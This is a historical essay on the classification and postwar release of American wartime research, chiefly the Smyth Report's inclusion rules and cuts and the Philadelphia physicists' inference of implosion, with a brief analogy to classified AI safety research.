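# How secret wartime science was released after 1945, and what that suggests for classified AI safety research

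## How was wartime research kept secret, and what did releasing it involve?

During the Second World War, the United States government paid for scientific research on a larger scale than ever before and kept much of it secret. From 1945 it released some of the results, but others stayed secret for years. The Smyth Report of August 1945 gave the public an official account of the atomic bomb project, and the wartime radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) later published its methods in 28 volumes.

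Research is classified when a government orders people to keep it secret and can punish those who disclose it without permission. Declassification is the official decision that the information no longer needs to be secret. It permits publication, but somebody still has to write the work up and print it before it joins the open literature, meaning the papers, books and reports that anyone may obtain and cite.

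### Secret research under contract

Before 1940 the federal government paid for little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture. In June of that year Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution of Washington, persuaded President Roosevelt to create a National Defense Research Committee (NDRC). A year later Roosevelt placed the committee inside a larger agency under Bush, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat (2022) put OSRD's spending at more than $536 million by the middle of 1946, over more than 2,500 contracts. By October 1941, before the United States entered the war, the work had drawn in 78 percent of the country's leading physicists.

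The NDRC decided at its first meeting to hire outside researchers instead of doing the research itself. One of its sections drafted each project, the committee voted on it, and Bush made the final decision. The contractor, a university or a firm, agreed to investigate a stated problem by whatever method it chose and to send the committee a final report by a set date. Contracts usually ran for a short period, such as six months, with an informal understanding that good progress would earn an extension. Many contractors began work under a letter of intent weeks or months before anyone signed the contract. OSRD paid overheads as well as direct costs. Most firms kept the first right to patent their inventions, but the government normally took that right at the big university laboratories.

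So the government was buying reports to a committee. Gross and Sampat count over 10,000 technical reports from OSRD's research and about 2,500 scientific articles. These figures give only a rough idea of how much of the work existed solely in internal reports, because one article can draw on several reports.

Universities had never done weapons research on this scale. *A Brief Analysis of University Research and Development Efforts* (Killian, 1982) counts more than 800 OSRD contracts with nonprofit institutions, most of them universities, worth over $330 million. Campuses once open to anyone now had security systems, sometimes with armed guards. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the NDRC modelled its rules on those of the Army and Navy. Its subcommittees had to classify sensitive material, obtain a clearance for every employee and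 compartmentalize information. Divisions with related problems could share members, but they were supposed to exchange only the information that the work required.

Radar became the NDRC's largest programme. A radar set sends out short pulses of radio waves and times the echo from a ship or an aircraft. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, so an echo that returns after 100 millionths of a second has come from an object about 15 kilometres away. Shorter waves, which engineers call microwaves, make better radar because even an antenna small enough to fit in an aircraft can focus them into a narrow beam. In 1940, no American tube could produce strong enough microwaves.

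The British had a tube, the cavity magnetron, that could produce powerful microwaves. Electrons inside it circle in a magnetic field past hollow chambers in a metal block and set up microwaves there. A British mission under Sir Henry Tizard brought one to the United States in the autumn of 1940. The NDRC then set up a laboratory at MIT to build radar around the magnetron, under the deliberately misleading name of Radiation Laboratory. Karl Compton, MIT's president, recalled in an introductory note to Henney's *Index* (1953), the last of the laboratory's volumes, that the Army at that time kept even its own generals away from radar equipment unless they were directly involved in operating it.

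### The physics of the bomb

The atomic project began with a discovery that any physicist could read about. In the winter of 1938–39, scientists in Germany, Denmark and Sweden found that a neutron, an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei, can split a uranium nucleus in two, a process called fission. The fragments weigh slightly less than the original nucleus, and the missing mass is released as energy. Each fission also releases two or three neutrons, and if enough of these split other nuclei, they start a chain reaction. The reproduction factor, k, is the ratio of the number of neutrons in one generation to the number in the generation before. After n generations the number of neutrons has changed by a factor of kⁿ, so the reaction dies out when k is below 1 and grows when k is above 1.

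Ordinary uranium will not explode because more than 99 percent of it is uranium-238, an isotope that absorbs many neutrons without splitting. Less than 1 percent is uranium-235, which slow neutrons can split. Isotopes of one element are chemically almost identical, so engineers had to separate them by their small difference in mass. They tried spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, forcing it through porous barriers that the lighter molecules pass through a little faster (gaseous diffusion), and bending beams of charged uranium atoms in a magnetic field.

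The other route to a bomb used a pile, the 1940s word for a nuclear reactor. It was literally a pile of graphite, with lumps of uranium set in it at regular intervals. The graphite, a form of carbon, served as a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that fewer are absorbed by uranium-238 and more split uranium-235. When uranium-238 does absorb a neutron, it turns first into neptunium, element 93, and then into plutonium, element 94. Plutonium also undergoes fission, and because it is a different element, chemists can extract it from the uranium.

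Enrico Fermi, an Italian physicist who had fled to New York, led the team that first made a pile work, in Chicago on 2 December 1942. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes a flattened ball of 57 layers, with cadmium strips that limited the reaction by absorbing neutrons. With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006 and the intensity doubled roughly every minute. The pile was a proof of principle, and Gross and Sampat note that it would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb.

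### Physicists withhold their own papers

Secrecy about fission began with physicists, more than a year before any government rule. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Weart, traces it to Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had worried about chain reactions since 1933. When Szilard urged Fermi early in 1939 to keep fission work quiet, Fermi answered "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction unlikely and regarded publication as part of the morality of science. Szilard thought it more cautious to assume that a chain reaction would work.

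In March 1939 Szilard and Fermi's group at Columbia University found that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and his friends then proposed to laboratories abroad that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to record who had been first, but that editors delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate privately among laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose team had just published the same discovery, did not. He disliked secrecy on principle, doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and feared losing credit and funds to those who broke it. A mistaken American press release had also led his team to think that the key result was already public. The Columbia physicists gave up on the plan and published. On 22 April Joliot's team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which, by Weart's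 account, helped to start official research programmes in Britain and Germany.

Szilard tried again in April 1940, at a meeting of the government's uranium committee. The only reply came from an admiral, who suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary on themselves. At first they did so piecemeal. Fermi had just measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it very low, which made graphite a promising moderator. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the result, but gave way when George Pegram, a senior colleague, made the same request. German physicists later measured too high a figure for carbon and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's number might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is speculation, though the German error is documented.

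In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the discovery of neptunium without realising that it pointed towards a bomb material, and the protests that followed helped to settle the argument over withholding papers. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin organised a committee to which journal editors sent doubtful papers. Its members read them by post and told the editors which to hold. Smyth stressed in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (the Smyth Report) that the arrangement was purely voluntary, and he hoped that the authors would get their credit after the war. Breit had promised them that the papers would eventually appear with their original dates.

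Fission research came under government rules that same June, when the uranium committee became part of the NDRC. The voluntary system stayed nominally in force until at least June 1945, but it soon had few papers to review, because most physicists had moved into war work and had nothing to submit. TIME reported that *The Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, had gone from two issues a month to one.

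### The Army takes over

Fission was a small item in OSRD's budget until a working bomb became a prospect. Smyth gives a total of about $300,000 for the sixteen uranium projects approved by November 1941, when the Radiation Laboratory already had several million. In March 1942 Roosevelt authorised the expanded project and asked for "absolute secrecy", in a note reproduced in Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*. The project's leaders wanted the Army in charge partly because they thought it could best enforce that secrecy. On 1 May 1943 OSRD handed its fission work to the Manhattan Project, the Army-led effort under General Leslie Groves.

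Groves applied the NDRC's principle of compartmentalization far more strictly and brought its enforcement under his own control, with eleven branch intelligence offices across the country. People learned only what their task required. Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, was a partial exception. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, held a weekly colloquium where scientists could discuss the work as a whole. Groves objected, and the two men compromised by admitting scientific staff and excluding technicians. Even so, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, Groves forbade talk of engineering details at other sites and of production schedules, which Los Alamos needed to know.

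Information still leaked. The Manhattan Project's official history records more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most cases were due to carelessness, but Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two Los Alamos scientists who did not know of each other's spying, passed weapon designs to the Soviet Union.

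### From secret file to printed page

Release after the war took three separate steps. Officials declassified topics by deciding which kinds of information were no longer secret. Reviewers declassified individual documents after checking that they contained nothing outside the released topics. Authors, editors and publishers turned the material into something the public could read.

The Manhattan Project's first declassification guide, dated 30 March 1946, listed by topic what reviewers could release. Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that reviewers still had to declassify reports "by document", and that they had cleared about 500 documents by the end of that year.

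The steps in releasing wartime research could be years apart, as they were for Fermi's pile. Smyth revealed in his book in August 1945 that uranium and graphite could sustain a chain reaction, but Fermi's own report on the experiment, with its measurements and control methods, remained classified until 7 November 1951. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the project in 1947, issued the report on 4 January 1952, and the *American Journal of Physics* printed it later that year, according to the references in Physics Today's *The birth of the nuclear age*. Fermi had published a short paper on the subject in 1946, so physicists already had some information, but the full report came out more than six years after Smyth's book. The project's extensive records also contained no narrative of the first chain reaction, so someone had to write one for the public in the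 autumn of 1946, according to Atomic Archive's *The First Pile*.

Papers that journals had held since before Pearl Harbor were easier to release, because their authors had already written them for publication. One of these, *Radioactive Element 94 from Deuterons on Uranium* (Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues, 1946), described bombarding uranium with nuclei of heavy hydrogen and finding signs of the element later named plutonium. *The Physical Review* received the letter on 28 January 1941 and printed it in April 1946, with the date of receipt and a note that the authors had voluntarily withheld it until the end of the war.

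APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) draws on letters from spring 1946, in which John Tate, the editor of *Physical Review*, asked Richard Tolman whether he should stop the publication of 18 withheld letters and articles. Tate thought they revealed nothing beyond what the Smyth Report had already indicated. Tolman, who had chaired the Manhattan Project's committee on declassification, replied that neither author nor editor had a legal duty to consult anyone, but that a prudent man would take advice because the Espionage Act might apply. It is unknown whether Tate took advice. The issue was published five years after plutonium was discovered and eight months after the bomb had made it famous.

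This history is relevant to AI because a government in a conflict might classify AI safety research, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, testing them for dangerous abilities and preventing harm from them. If the analogy holds, the findings would reach the open literature only after officials released the topic, reviewers cleared the documents and someone made the effort to publish the results.

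## What did the Smyth Report disclose, and what did it leave out?

The Smyth Report covered the atomic project from the physics of fission to the plants that produced uranium-235 and plutonium, but it contained very little about the bomb itself. The government published part of the secret work to inform the public while protecting the rest. The historian Wellerstein (2017), in a work also titled *The Smyth Report*, wrote that he knew of no other concise history of a secret weapon that came out within days of the weapon's first use.

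### A history written in secret

Henry DeWolf Smyth chaired the physics department at Princeton and worked part-time for the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago. In the autumn of 1943 he discussed a public report with Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago work, and then with James Conant, the president of Harvard and chairman of the NDRC. Bush and Conant exchanged letters about the idea in March 1944. Smyth wrote in a 1962 article, *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, that he was asked to write the report that same month, and a formal letter from Groves followed in April. *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* (Graham, 2025) dates the commission to early 1945, but Groves had received an outline and a rough draft months earlier.

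The project's leaders were preparing for the period between the first use of the bomb and the passage of laws to control it. Wellerstein recounts that they drafted such laws, considered international control and planned what they called "Publicity". Arthur Page, a vice president of the telephone company AT&T, wrote the statement that President Truman would issue after the bombing. William Laurence of the New York Times wrote articles for other newspapers to copy. Smyth's history was to give a fuller account.

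Smyth wrote the report in a Princeton office with bars on the windows and an armed guard day and night. He could visit the project's sites and read their documents, access that Groves's compartmentalization denied to almost everyone else. He had earlier worked for several research groups that were forbidden to communicate with one another, and according to Graham, he joked that the law did not allow him to talk to himself.

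Smyth planned to write a complete account without regard for secrecy, let the people who had done the work correct it, and then remove the secret parts once someone had decided which parts were secret. Throughout, nobody could tell him whether the report would be published.

### Why officials wanted to publish

In the preface to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, Smyth (1945) explained that he wrote the report because citizens bear the final responsibility for national policy and can exercise it wisely only if they are informed. He did not expect the average citizen to understand how an atomic bomb works, so he wrote for the country's engineers and scientists, who could explain to everyone else what such bombs might do. Bush and Conant had proposed the report for much the same reason.

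Groves stated in the foreword that the book contained all the scientific information the government could safely release. He told readers not to ask anyone connected with the project for more, and warned that people who disclosed or obtained more without authorisation were "subject to severe penalties under the Espionage Act." The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Smyth Report* includes the full foreword.

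The roughly 500,000 people who had worked on the bomb could talk about whatever was in the Smyth Report, but had to assume that everything else was still secret. Groves feared that without a clear limit, the secrets would escape through many small leaks. By Wellerstein's account, he had learned this at Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington State, where he tried to stop the local press from printing anything about the site. Reporters dug up a good deal for themselves when they were told nothing, but usually wrote their story and moved on when they were given a little information.

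Smyth found it odd that his report had the support of both those who wanted to publish the most and those who wanted to publish the least. They could agree because voters didn't need the same facts as someone building a bomb. Smyth gave two examples of facts he had left out: the nature of the barriers used in gaseous diffusion, and a neutron-absorbing form of xenon that had nearly kept the Hanford plant from running. He argued that both would have been enormously valuable to anyone building a bomb but mattered little to a reader who wanted to understand the scope of the project.

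### The rules for inclusion

Accounts differ on who wrote the rules, which were the first declassification rules for the bomb. Quist credits Smyth and Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, and says Conant approved the result. Groves told the Senate in 1946 that he had drawn them up himself in consultation with Bush, Conant and Tolman, and that the Secretary of War had later approved them. Smyth remembered receiving them as orders. The earliest written version that Wellerstein cites is in a letter from Groves to Smyth of 21 May 1945.

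They consisted of three groups of two conditions each. The names in the left-hand column are shorthand and do not come from the rules.

| Group | One condition | The other condition |
|---|---|---|
| Worth publishing | A reader needs it for a reasonable understanding of the project as a whole | It has true scientific interest and would probably help scientists in the United States |
| Within reach | Competent scientists generally know it already | Competent scientists could deduce or guess it from existing knowledge and the fact that the project had succeeded |
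| Little help to a bomb-maker | It has no real bearing on producing atomic bombs | Fifteen competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory |

Quist writes that information had to meet at least one condition in every group. But his text of the rules has "or" between "within reach" and "little help", so meeting a condition in either group would have been enough. Any fact that scientists already knew or could deduce would also meet a "little help" condition, since fifteen of them could certainly establish it within a year. Requiring both groups would therefore have limited the report to what outsiders knew or could work out. With "or", Smyth could also include facts that no outsider could guess, provided that they were harmless or easy to rediscover.

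The "or" is probably correct, meaning that information had to meet only one of the conditions. Two of the report's thirteen chapters are administrative history, and physicists could not have deduced from existing knowledge which committees had approved which contracts. Such facts qualify only because they have no real bearing on making a bomb. The rules may have applied only to technical matters, in which case these chapters are weak evidence. But Wellerstein, who worked from the archival documents, also describes the conditions as alternatives: information had to be already known, fairly obvious or of no real use in producing bombs.

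The college-laboratory condition allowed the release of a discovery that other people could easily make, because keeping it secret would have delayed a rival by a year at most. The drafters were still adjusting the wording on 31 July, when they made the standard stricter by changing "can be deduced" to "will surely be deduced".

Basic fission physics easily meets the criteria for release, because readers needed it to follow the rest of the project and competent scientists already knew it. Smyth recalled that before the American project got under way in 1940, physicists understood the principles of all the methods it later used to separate isotopes, and even expected uranium-238 to yield plutonium.

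Whether the report could disclose plutonium chemistry depended on the level of detail. Any chemist could infer that some chemical process would extract plutonium from uranium. The process used at Hanford was unknown to outsiders and bore directly on making bombs, so it could be released only if a college team could have found it within a year. Groves thought the average scientist could hardly do such work without materials he had no way of getting, so on that view the process had to be left out.

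Smyth could state in general terms that the bomb's designers had to find a way to bring the fissionable material together so that it would explode. The project's solutions to this problem were neither publicly known nor harmless to disclose. According to Quist, information on the actual construction of a bomb was excluded in any case.

Pile "poisoning" was harder to judge. Some fission products absorb neutrons, and as they build up in a running pile they lower the reproduction factor k and can stop the chain reaction. Competent scientists could guess that some poisoning would occur. They were much less likely to guess that one form of xenon would absorb neutrons strongly enough to threaten a whole plant, and no college laboratory had a production pile to test this. The general idea might therefore meet the criteria for release, but the xenon measurement would not. Groves seems to have treated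 the subject as borderline, since he allowed one sentence alluding to it in the August version and then removed it from the Princeton edition.

### What Smyth had to cut

Smyth's letters to Oppenheimer show how this worked for Los Alamos, the most secret site. On 1 February 1945 he sent a first draft of the Los Alamos chapter and suggested that Richard Feynman, a young physicist there, might look it over. Smyth had planned to write first and censor later, but he had already left out nearly all the numerical constants because he thought they would add little and might force him to revise the whole chapter before publication. Nobody at Los Alamos found time to answer, according to Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*.

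In April Smyth tried again with a new draft. Groves and Conant had told him that Oppenheimer disliked the chapter, but they could not say what was wrong with it. They had also told him to remove a critical remark about the choice of site. He had put such remarks into several chapters expecting them to be cut, because he wanted the draft to record that people had held these opinions.

The larger cuts concerned the work itself. Smyth could state the ordnance problem, that of turning the material into a weapon, but had to leave out every approach to solving it. The nuclear physics could stay, but Groves wanted the metallurgy and much of the chemistry removed because of the scarce materials they required. Smyth admitted that he was "not entirely clear how this criterion should be applied". The criterion resembles the later condition about fifteen scientists in a college laboratory and may be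 its source.

Groves and Conant also wanted the report to name more people. Groves expected scientists and contractors who felt overlooked to claim their share of the credit after the war, and he feared they would reveal secrets in the process.

Oppenheimer finally replied on 14 April with a list of corrections. Most of them concerned passages that never reached the public, including the early history of implosion, the method of assembly used in the Nagasaki bomb. The published chapter of *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* briefly describes how the laboratory began and who ran it, and states the design problem in elementary terms. It more or less stops in April 1943, over two years before the first test. Smyth warned readers in the chapter's opening paragraph that security kept him from discussing much of the work, but they could not see where he had made the cuts.

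The published report covered Hanford in even less detail, though the site had taken a fifth of the project's resources. By Wellerstein's count, it got two paragraphs. The report's three chapters on the plutonium work dealt mostly with earlier research and the general problem of production.

The chapter on gaseous diffusion explains the principle and works through some basic calculations but, as Wellerstein points out, contains nothing on how to make the special barriers. It barely hints at the corrosion that could have destroyed the plant and does not mention how the engineers prevented it. An untrained reader might still take the chapter for a detailed account. *Serifs and Secrecy* (Bahde, 2021) notes that Smyth also left out how much fissionable material a bomb needs and how fast the plants could produce bombs.

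The largest disclosure had come from the bombing of Hiroshima. Groves told a House committee in October 1945 that the big secret was the fact that the bomb worked, which no one on the project had known until it had spent almost $2 billion. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had organised the first attempts to withhold fission papers, agreed that the bomb's use had revealed the most. He estimated at the same hearings that it had revealed half of the scientific secrets and that the Smyth Report had revealed half of the rest. These fractions should not be taken literally, because secrets cannot be counted and Szilard described the only secrets left as engineering know-how, even though his figures imply that a quarter of the scientific secrets remained.

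### Why physics dominates the report

The Smyth Report gives physicists the leading part in the bomb project, although chemists, metallurgists and engineers did much of the work. At Los Alamos in August 1944, the divisions devoted to physics had about 20 percent of the staff, chemistry had 22 percent, and engineering and ordnance had 28 percent. These figures are approximate because many groups mixed disciplines. For years Smyth received angry letters about the report's emphasis on physicists, especially from chemists and metallurgists.

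In her 2008 Princeton dissertation, the historian Rebecca Press Schwartz gave two explanations for the report's emphasis on physics. Officials considered basic physics safer to release than chemistry or engineering, and Smyth, as a physicist, had his own sense of which science was interesting. She also argued that later histories copied this emphasis, so people still think of the bomb mainly as an achievement of physics.

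Jimena Canales, another historian of science, rejected both explanations in The Atlantic in April 2017. She proposed that officials had played down chemistry to keep the public from associating the bomb with the poison gas of the First World War. Smyth and Conant had both worked on chemical weapons in that war. People in the Manhattan Project had discussed radioactive poisons, and some of the Chicago scientists had opposed using the bomb partly because it might seem related to prohibited weapons.

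Wellerstein replied that nothing connects these facts to the writing of the report, although many of its drafts and much of the correspondence survive. He also objected to the chronology. Officials did try to deny or suppress news of radiation sickness, but Japanese reports of it didn't reach them until late August, and Smyth had finished his text by 31 July. The only earlier scare was a claim in the New York Times on 8 August that Hiroshima would stay radioactive for seventy years. A few sentences added to the copies for journalists seem to answer that claim by explaining that the bomb had left little radioactivity on the ground. Canales responded only that she was now more convinced of her thesis.

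Smyth's April letter also counts against her. He had included ordnance, metallurgy and chemistry in his draft and was removing them on instructions from Groves and Conant. Groves's stated reason for cutting the chemistry was the difficulty of obtaining materials, not public opinion. The letter is also the best evidence for Schwartz's security explanation.

It gives less support to her point about Smyth's own interests. Wellerstein gives that point more weight than he thinks other readers of her work have. Physicists had started the project and held many of its senior posts, and they regarded fission as what made this bomb different from other weapons. That view could have shaped how Smyth told the story even where the rules left him free to choose. Both explanations can be true, and security accounts for the particular cuts on record.

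Graham goes further and calls the report a successful misinformation campaign, intended to make it harder for other countries to build a bomb. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, objected in a letter to the magazine that published her article. He wrote that the report's information was accurate and that its purpose was to show journalists and the project's workers what was secret and what was not. The surviving rules and letters support him, because they concern what to leave out and contain no instruction to state anything false. But Graham is right that the report gave readers a distorted picture of who had built the bomb, because its accurate statements about physics were accompanied by so little about chemistry and engineering.

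### British doubts and Truman's decision

By mid-July 1945 Smyth had an almost final draft. Project staff made fifty copies in secret, and couriers took them under armed guard to selected leaders, who had to read them and hand them back at once, some within hours. Many simply signed a statement that they were satisfied. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Manhattan District, the Army organisation in charge of the project, sent a detailed review. He wanted the report to state that the Army had no responsibility for it beyond asking Smyth to write it, but the report included no such statement.

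The British were partners in the project, so Groves needed their consent to publish the report. On 2 August, Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, held a two-hour meeting at which Groves and Conant tried to assure him that the report would not give vital secrets to the Soviet Union. James Chadwick, the head of the British scientists on the project, also attended. He had not yet read the report and could not understand why the Americans wanted to publish it. He was alarmed when he read it.

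Groves and Conant changed Chadwick's mind about the report. He then wrote that a report of this kind "may well be necessary" to protect the essential facts, which was Groves's argument. According to Quist, Chadwick estimated that the report would save a foreign programme no more than three months. Wellerstein writes that the British gave way under pressure, so Chadwick may not have changed his mind entirely freely.

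The final decision waited until Truman returned from the Potsdam conference. On 9 August, the day of the Nagasaki bombing, Stimson, Bush, Conant, Groves and others met Truman at the White House and set out the arguments for and against release. Bush recalled in his memoirs that Truman said he regretted having to make such decisions, then told them to release the report.

Histories give two release dates for the Smyth Report because the War Department set different times for radio and newspapers. It gave copies to the press on 11 August and let broadcasters use the contents from nine o'clock that evening, but newspapers had to wait for their 12 August editions. Quist dates the release to the 11th, while OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, an Energy Department account, dates it to the 12th.

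### Editions, sales and critics

The Pentagon had already printed the report for release and locked the copies away. The usual figure is a thousand copies, but Michael Zinman, a book collector, disputes it in a comment on Graham's article. He says a colleague told him that there were three batches of 2,000, and that the figure of a thousand began as a bibliographer's guess.

The report was supposed to be titled "Atomic Bombs", but that was too revealing to print in advance, so Groves's staff had a rubber stamp made to add the title at the last moment. In the rush, they stamped only the copies deposited for copyright. The public's copies were titled *A General Account of the Development of Methods of Using Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, and people soon called the book the Smyth Report.

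Every copy of the Smyth Report carried a notice permitting anyone to reproduce it in whole or in part. Smyth held the copyright, mainly so that nobody else could claim it. Finding a commercial publisher was harder. Editors at McGraw-Hill thought the text dull and rather technical and suggested a rewrite. Smyth refused, because he would have had to take the new version through censorship again. He then gave the book to Princeton University Press on condition that he receive no royalties.

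Paper was still scarce, and the press first found enough for only 30,000 copies. It found more during printing, which explains why Bahde gives a first edition of 30,000 and Graham one of 60,000. The book went on sale in mid-September and sold out on the day of publication, according to Graham, or within two weeks, according to Bahde. The Government Printing Office printed another 10,000 copies at about the same time, and the journal *Reviews of Modern Physics* reprinted the text in October.

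The report stayed on the New York Times bestseller list from 14 October 1945 to 20 January 1946. By the time it went out of print in 1973, Princeton had sold almost 127,000 copies, 62,612 in paperback and 64,129 in hardback. Translations appeared in more than 40 languages.

Some senior officials thought the report had revealed too much. At the Senate hearings on his appointment, David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the AEC, called its release a serious, though authorised, breach of security. Eisenhower complained that it gave away "too many details, to no useful purpose". Quist notes that Eisenhower knew Smyth was in the room when he said this.

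Smyth did not answer in print until 1962. He found it hard to see how the postwar public debate, which ended with Congress placing atomic energy under a civilian commission, could have taken place with less information. Smyth was defending his own book, and there is no way to test his claim. He also thought that continued secrecy might have delayed other countries by a few months, or even a year or two, but that by 1962 this no longer seemed very important.

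## Could readers work out what the Smyth Report withheld?

The Smyth Report could protect the remaining secrets only if readers could not infer them from what it disclosed. Within months, nine scientists in Philadelphia who had never worked on the bomb inferred one of the subjects that Smyth had been ordered to omit. The Soviet translation included a sentence about the Hanford piles that Groves had cut from the Princeton edition.

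### The Philadelphia seminars

In the autumn of 1945, many former Manhattan Project scientists campaigned to reopen nuclear research. The founders of what became the Federation of American Scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept". They said that Soviet scientists could discover the same facts of nature as Americans, so secrecy would slow them only a little, and that it would damage American science, which needed open communication. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) reconstructs from archives how a group at the University of Pennsylvania set out to prove the point.

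William Stephens, an assistant professor of physics, led the group of five teachers and four graduate students, the youngest of them 22. They had spent the war on radar, so they had no legal duty to keep the bomb project's secrets. Knut Krieger taught chemistry and Margaret Lewis had trained as an astronomer, though the group is usually described as nine physicists. Each gave seminars on one part of the subject: Lewis on the elements beyond uranium, Krieger on plutonium chemistry, Simon Pasternack on piles, and Park Miller on fast-neutron fission, including the bomb itself. None of them was an expert on the topic they presented, and they wanted to show that expertise wasn't necessary.

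They worked from the Smyth Report and from physics papers published before the war, such as Niels Bohr and John Wheeler's 1939 theory of fission. They reasoned further than Smyth had gone wherever they thought they could. Graham considers the report's emphasis on physics misleading, but it did not delay this group for long, since Krieger's seminars covered the separation of plutonium from spent fuel, which Smyth had barely mentioned.

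By early 1946 they had turned their notes into a book manuscript, *Nuclear Fission and Atomic Energy*. Gaylord Harnwell, who chaired the physics department, wrote in the introduction that a physicist in any country could learn everything in it by reworking Smyth's report and the recent literature.

The problem was chapter 11, which Miller had based on his lecture about the bomb. Smyth had named only one "obvious method" of assembling the explosive material. The chapter discussed that method and then proposed implosion. Its authors did not know that the Nagasaki bomb had used implosion. Officials avoided even the word "implosion", and they kept the idea classified until 1951, two years after the first Soviet test.

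So outsiders could work out the principle of a major omitted subject in a few months, without a laboratory. Under the college-laboratory standard in Smyth's rules, the idea of implosion alone arguably qualified for release, but a working design did not, because Los Alamos had needed a large scientific effort to produce one and the chapter gave only a simplified description. The outsiders also could not check which of their guesses were right.

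William Parsons, a naval officer who had run ordnance engineering at Los Alamos, doubted that the group had worked it out unaided. In January 1947, younger members of the department proudly told him about the book over drinks. He suspected that the group had tried out its guesses on former Los Alamos physicists and watched how they reacted, which he called "a most effective and unfair form of spying". He seems to have had no evidence for this, but an unguarded reaction would leave none. If he was right, the case is a weaker test of what Smyth's readers could deduce. The group also had sources besides Smyth. Stephens told officials that the figure for plutonium production came from Bohr, quoted in the New York Times, and that "implosion" was in the dictionary. That accounts for the word, but not for how the group thought of applying it to a bomb.

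### How officials handled the manuscript

The authors offered the book to McGraw-Hill. Two outside critics who read it for the publisher warned that the War Department would probably consider some sections classified. The authors then held a press conference to denounce scientific censorship, although no government censor had yet seen the manuscript. Soon afterwards they agreed to send the War Department a copy, and asked the department to confirm that people were free to publish summaries of unclassified work along with their own conclusions.

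The request reached the Manhattan Project's Declassification Office, which had recently begun reviewing papers by the project's own scientists and had never considered a book by outsiders. The office sent the difficult chapters to Los Alamos. Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer as director, read them with John Manley, the scientist appointed as Responsible Reviewer to judge documents on weapons design.

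Chapter 11 clearly broke their rules, but any objection would reveal something to the authors. Bradbury and Manley explained in a teletype of 23 May 1946 that officials could ask the authors to omit all mention of assembly methods, but that a more specific request would give information away. Bradbury expected many such cases and urged the War Department to say only that the book did not involve the project's work.

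He gave this advice because the authors had only a list of possibilities, and an official who objected to one item would have confirmed it.

Groves decided to object anyway. In July William Hutchinson, the director of the Declassification Office, visited Stephens and Miller in Philadelphia twice. He accused the group of having seen secret reports, and Stephens replied that their sources were Bohr and the dictionary. The two physicists offered to rewrite the section on bomb design. That satisfied Hutchinson, but Groves wanted the section removed. The physicists could tell from these objections which of their guesses mattered. Hutchinson recorded that the War Department preferred potential enemies to work out implosion for themselves instead of reading about it in American publications.

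Hutchinson told them that the War Department would write a letter clearing the book if they dropped the section, and that their publisher would receive a letter of objection if they kept it. They agreed to drop it, provided that Groves personally stated in writing that they were under no suspicion. The War Department sent its approval, but in October Groves declined to write the statement, saying that he knew too little about the matter and had not accused anyone.

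Bernard Goodman was the youngest member of the group. His son wrote to the Princeton Alumni Weekly that officials had not censored the authors, who were "persuaded" to leave out implosion. He is right in the narrow sense that no official ordered the cut. But the authors knew that Hutchinson was ready to send a War Department letter objecting to their book about the bomb, and few publishers in 1946 would have ignored one.

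### Why the book took until 1948

The authors had already agreed to cut the section when the AEC took over in January 1947 under the Atomic Energy Act. The Act left it unclear whether the new secrecy rules covered ideas that private citizens had come up with on their own. Parsons found the early draft of chapter 11 in the Manhattan Project's files. He did not know about the cut, and apparently neither did the AEC's commissioners. He warned that they might all be liable if they let the chapter appear.

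Stephens explained the agreement to Robert Bacher, a commissioner who had worked at Los Alamos. But the authors had sent out 30 or 40 copies of the original manuscript and seminar notes, and if the section was secret, the government would have to recover them all. The publisher had apparently lost the list of recipients. An FBI agent suggested that Stephens rewrite the list from memory, and Stephens wrote to Bacher to ask what would happen to the people on it.

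Another publisher then showed interest but wanted the AEC's approval first. Stephens was reluctant to ask for it, since the dispute had begun when the group asked officials for their opinion. In February 1948 the AEC replied that it could not approve the book because the text did not seem to match the July 1946 agreement in several respects.

*Nuclear Fission and Atomic Energy* came out late that year. It included Chapter 11, but the chapter stopped before any specifics of bomb design. Material that had been new in 1945 was now out of date, and one of the few journals to announce the book described it as a review of facts already in the literature. Wellerstein found no sign that anyone reviewed it. Robert Vought had worked on the book as a graduate student, and it counted against him when the AEC held a hearing on his security clearance in late 1948.

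The authors had therefore shown officials what outsiders could deduce, but the public never saw the demonstration. In later cases the government mostly followed Bradbury's policy of not commenting. According to Wellerstein, the policy worked largely because few people tested it before the 1970s.

### The sentence about Hanford

The sentence Groves cut was about pile poisoning. The army's August printing explained the general effect and added that an unforeseen case of it "very nearly prevents operation of the Hanford piles". The Princeton edition kept the explanation but dropped that sentence.

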